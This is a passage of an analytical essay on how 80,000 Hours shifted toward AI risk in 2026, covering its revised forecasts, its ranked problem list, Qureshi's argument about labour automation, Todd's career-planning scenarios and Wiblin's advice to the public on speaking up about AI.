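Todd scored his own forecasts, but the scores are public and most of his errors were in the same direction. The scores are good evidence that AI has progressed faster than 80,000 Hours expected on problems with checkable answers, but weaker evidence about the open-ended work that Wiblin worried about. Todd also predicted correctly that most of the economy would carry on much as normal.

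In November some forecasters went much further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping. They now all expect that, unless people deliberately slow down, an AI system will arrive in 2027 that is so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. In August the forecaster who expected this soonest had put the chance of it happening before 2029 at 50%.

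80,000 Hours does not appear to have revised its official forecast since the change in early 2026, although its co-founder and its best-known podcast host have both publicly moved towards earlier dates. "Within the next decade" is loose enough to cover all of these views, but that makes it less useful to a reader choosing between a job now and a five-year doctorate.

### The 2026 list of problems

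In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) named misaligned AI, extreme concentration of power and biological dangers that AI makes worse as the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". Its website listed seven core problems in the same order in September 2026, starting with loss of control, extreme concentrations of power and engineered pandemics, followed by war between great powers, factory farming, global health and climate change. In 2023 climate change had ranked above factory farming and global health.

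Six "emerging priorities" follow: the moral status of digital minds (whether AI systems could have interests that people ought to respect), gradual disempowerment, catastrophic misuse of AI, risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, the use of AI to improve decisions, and the governance of space. Most of these topics had few or no specialists a decade ago, and staff are less sure how to make progress on them.

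80,000 Hours grouped most of this under the single heading of risks from AI until 2025, although the dangers have different causes and need different remedies. If researchers built a system that always obeyed its owner, that would largely solve the problem of losing control to machines, but would also make seizing power easier, because the owner would no longer need soldiers, officials or workers who might refuse. A system good only at biology could help someone make a weapon long before anyone builds AGI. Digital minds might themselves be harmed.

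A reader also needs to know which of these problems to work on, because the jobs differ. An engineer who can test whether a model is deceiving its users may be unable to help with the constitutional limits that would stop a coup. After the change of strategy, Bowerman spent several weeks comparing dangers within AI, including misalignment, coups and the treatment of digital minds. The staff, who in 2016 had been asking whether to choose AI or global health, were now asking which AI problem to choose.

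### The argument in the new AI article

*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, which Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote for 80,000 Hours in February 2026, introduces this list. Qureshi had studied AI forecasts at another organisation before joining the staff. Wiblin's 2017 profile illustrated the danger with a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal, whereas Qureshi's five-step argument begins with labour.

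1. AI could replace human labour in the most economically valuable fields. A cash machine took over one task and left bank tellers with others, but a system that could also run the bank's computers, plan its strategy and advise its customers would leave them very little.
2. Replacing that much labour could transform society as farming and the steam engine did. Until now, growth has depended on how fast people could produce ideas and put them into practice.
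3. The change could be very fast. Once an AI can do an engineer's job, its owners could run somewhere between thousands and hundreds of millions of copies. If AI systems also do AI research, each generation could help build a better one, and some researchers think a century of progress could fit into a decade.
4. Rapid change would bring severe dangers, including the ones at the top of the list, before institutions could adapt. It took about 50 years to get from the first scientific warnings about global warming to the Paris climate agreement.
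5. People can do something about these dangers, and few are trying. Qureshi estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important ones, while the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, employs 3,000 to 4,000.

Qureshi thinks the third step could fail in several ways. AI may never be able to improve itself, or progress may have to wait for chips, energy and data. Some jobs, such as managing a project for months, may take much longer to automate and delay everything else. Institutions and culture may also have mattered more to past growth than the argument implies. In each case Qureshi still expects serious risks, but slower change would give people more time to respond, and it would be harder to say whether AI should rank above a problem like factory farming.

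Qureshi replies that the stakes justify preparing even if the chance of rapid change is only 10%. Like Wiblin's 2017 point about fire insurance, this is a good reason for thousands more people to prepare. It is not enough to justify an organisation's decision to stop researching everything else, unless the organisation believes that the chance is much higher or that other advisers will cover the rest.

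The article also reports how far experts disagree. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average, while superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. On the old scoring table, 3% scores 15 points for scale, the same as Wiblin gave AI in 2017, and 0.38% scores about 13. Using the superforecasters' estimate would therefore have cut AI's lead over health in poor countries from a little over six points to about four and a half, still more than the three that 80,000 Hours considered close. Qureshi expects that both groups would now predict powerful AI sooner and so estimate a higher risk. Todd found that the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress since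 the tournament more than the specialists had, which supports the first part of Qureshi's prediction.

### A book for uncertain forecasts

Todd's career guide came out as a book in 2026, titled *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*. Qureshi (2026) interviewed him on the organisation's podcast about three scenarios for planning a career, from AGI by 2029 to a decades-long plateau in AI progress. Todd argues that not everyone needs to bet on the earliest date, because people at different stages have very different chances to influence events.

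A senior government official can affect AI policy this year and would lose that chance by waiting. The official also has little to gain from more training, and so should act as if AGI were near. A new graduate can do much less now. If AGI arrives in 2029, a doctorate that ends in 2031 will be too late to help prepare for it, but the graduate might not have achieved much by 2029 anyway. If it arrives in 2034, the doctorate could make the graduate far more useful for three years. A graduate might therefore sensibly plan for the later date even while thinking the earlier one quite likely.

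This advice partly makes up for the vagueness of the official forecast, since readers can use it without knowing which date is right. It also addresses the concern of some forum critics that the organisation would push every student into AI at once. 80,000 Hours still says that not everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI.

### Speaking to the general public

80,000 Hours also made more video under the new strategy. The podcast began as recorded conversations, but Wiblin's July episode was a scripted video with six credited editors. In May 2026, Koehler (2026) reported in *80 000 hours is hiring a lot right now come join us* that the organisation had grown to 50 staff and was recruiting for its video, website, advising and operations teams. In 2025, 80,000 Hours had said it was narrowing its focus partly because it had too few writers and researchers to cover AI well. If it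 keeps growing and still publishes nothing new on global health, a staff shortage will no longer be a good explanation.

Most viewers of a popular video can't change jobs, so on 25 November 2026 Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, offered them seven projects and told them to pick one and start that week. The first three are telling friends, family and colleagues candidly about one's concerns, speaking up on social media, and writing to, phoning and visiting elected representatives. He thinks that people decide which opinions are reasonable by listening to those they trust, and that talking to a friend may lead that friend to take a full-time job in the field. On social media, he says, someone is paying for large numbers of automated accounts that oppose regulation, so ordinary people need to show what they really think.

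Wiblin says that large majorities of voters in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that it is not among the issues they care about most. He argues that if it were, the American government could stop the race to superintelligence without much difficulty. Only a few thousand experts know how to pursue it, and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. He thinks the United States and China could agree on a treaty much more easily if China also came to see the race as too dangerous.

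This is a marked change of emphasis from the 2025 forum debate, when Koehler thought that trying to stop development worldwide would be a bad strategy. Wiblin was giving his own view, and he wants governments to develop superintelligence carefully rather than give it up for ever. But he published that view in the organisation's newsletter, and it brings 80,000 Hours closer to what Colbourn had asked for.

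Wiblin is least convincing on what should happen if China refuses. He lists briefings, concessions, threats and, as a last resort, sabotage of Chinese AI projects, which he thinks American agents have probably already infiltrated. Threats and sabotage between nuclear powers could start the kind of war that 80,000 Hours ranks fourth among its core problems. In 2017 he had warned that careless talk to governments might set off an arms race, and the organisation later advised newcomers to policy not to push for specific proposals in their first few years. The newer advice is for almost everyone to speak up. It may have changed because few officials had heard of the problem in 2017, whereas by 2026 the race he feared had begun.

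Wiblin concedes that one person's effect is modest and relies on the combined effect of many people. 80,000 Hours has spent more than a decade trying to count the careers it has changed, with mixed success, and conversations between friends will be much harder to count. The organization could start with the part of his claim about careers, by asking everyone who applies for advice whether a friend's warning about AI prompted them.
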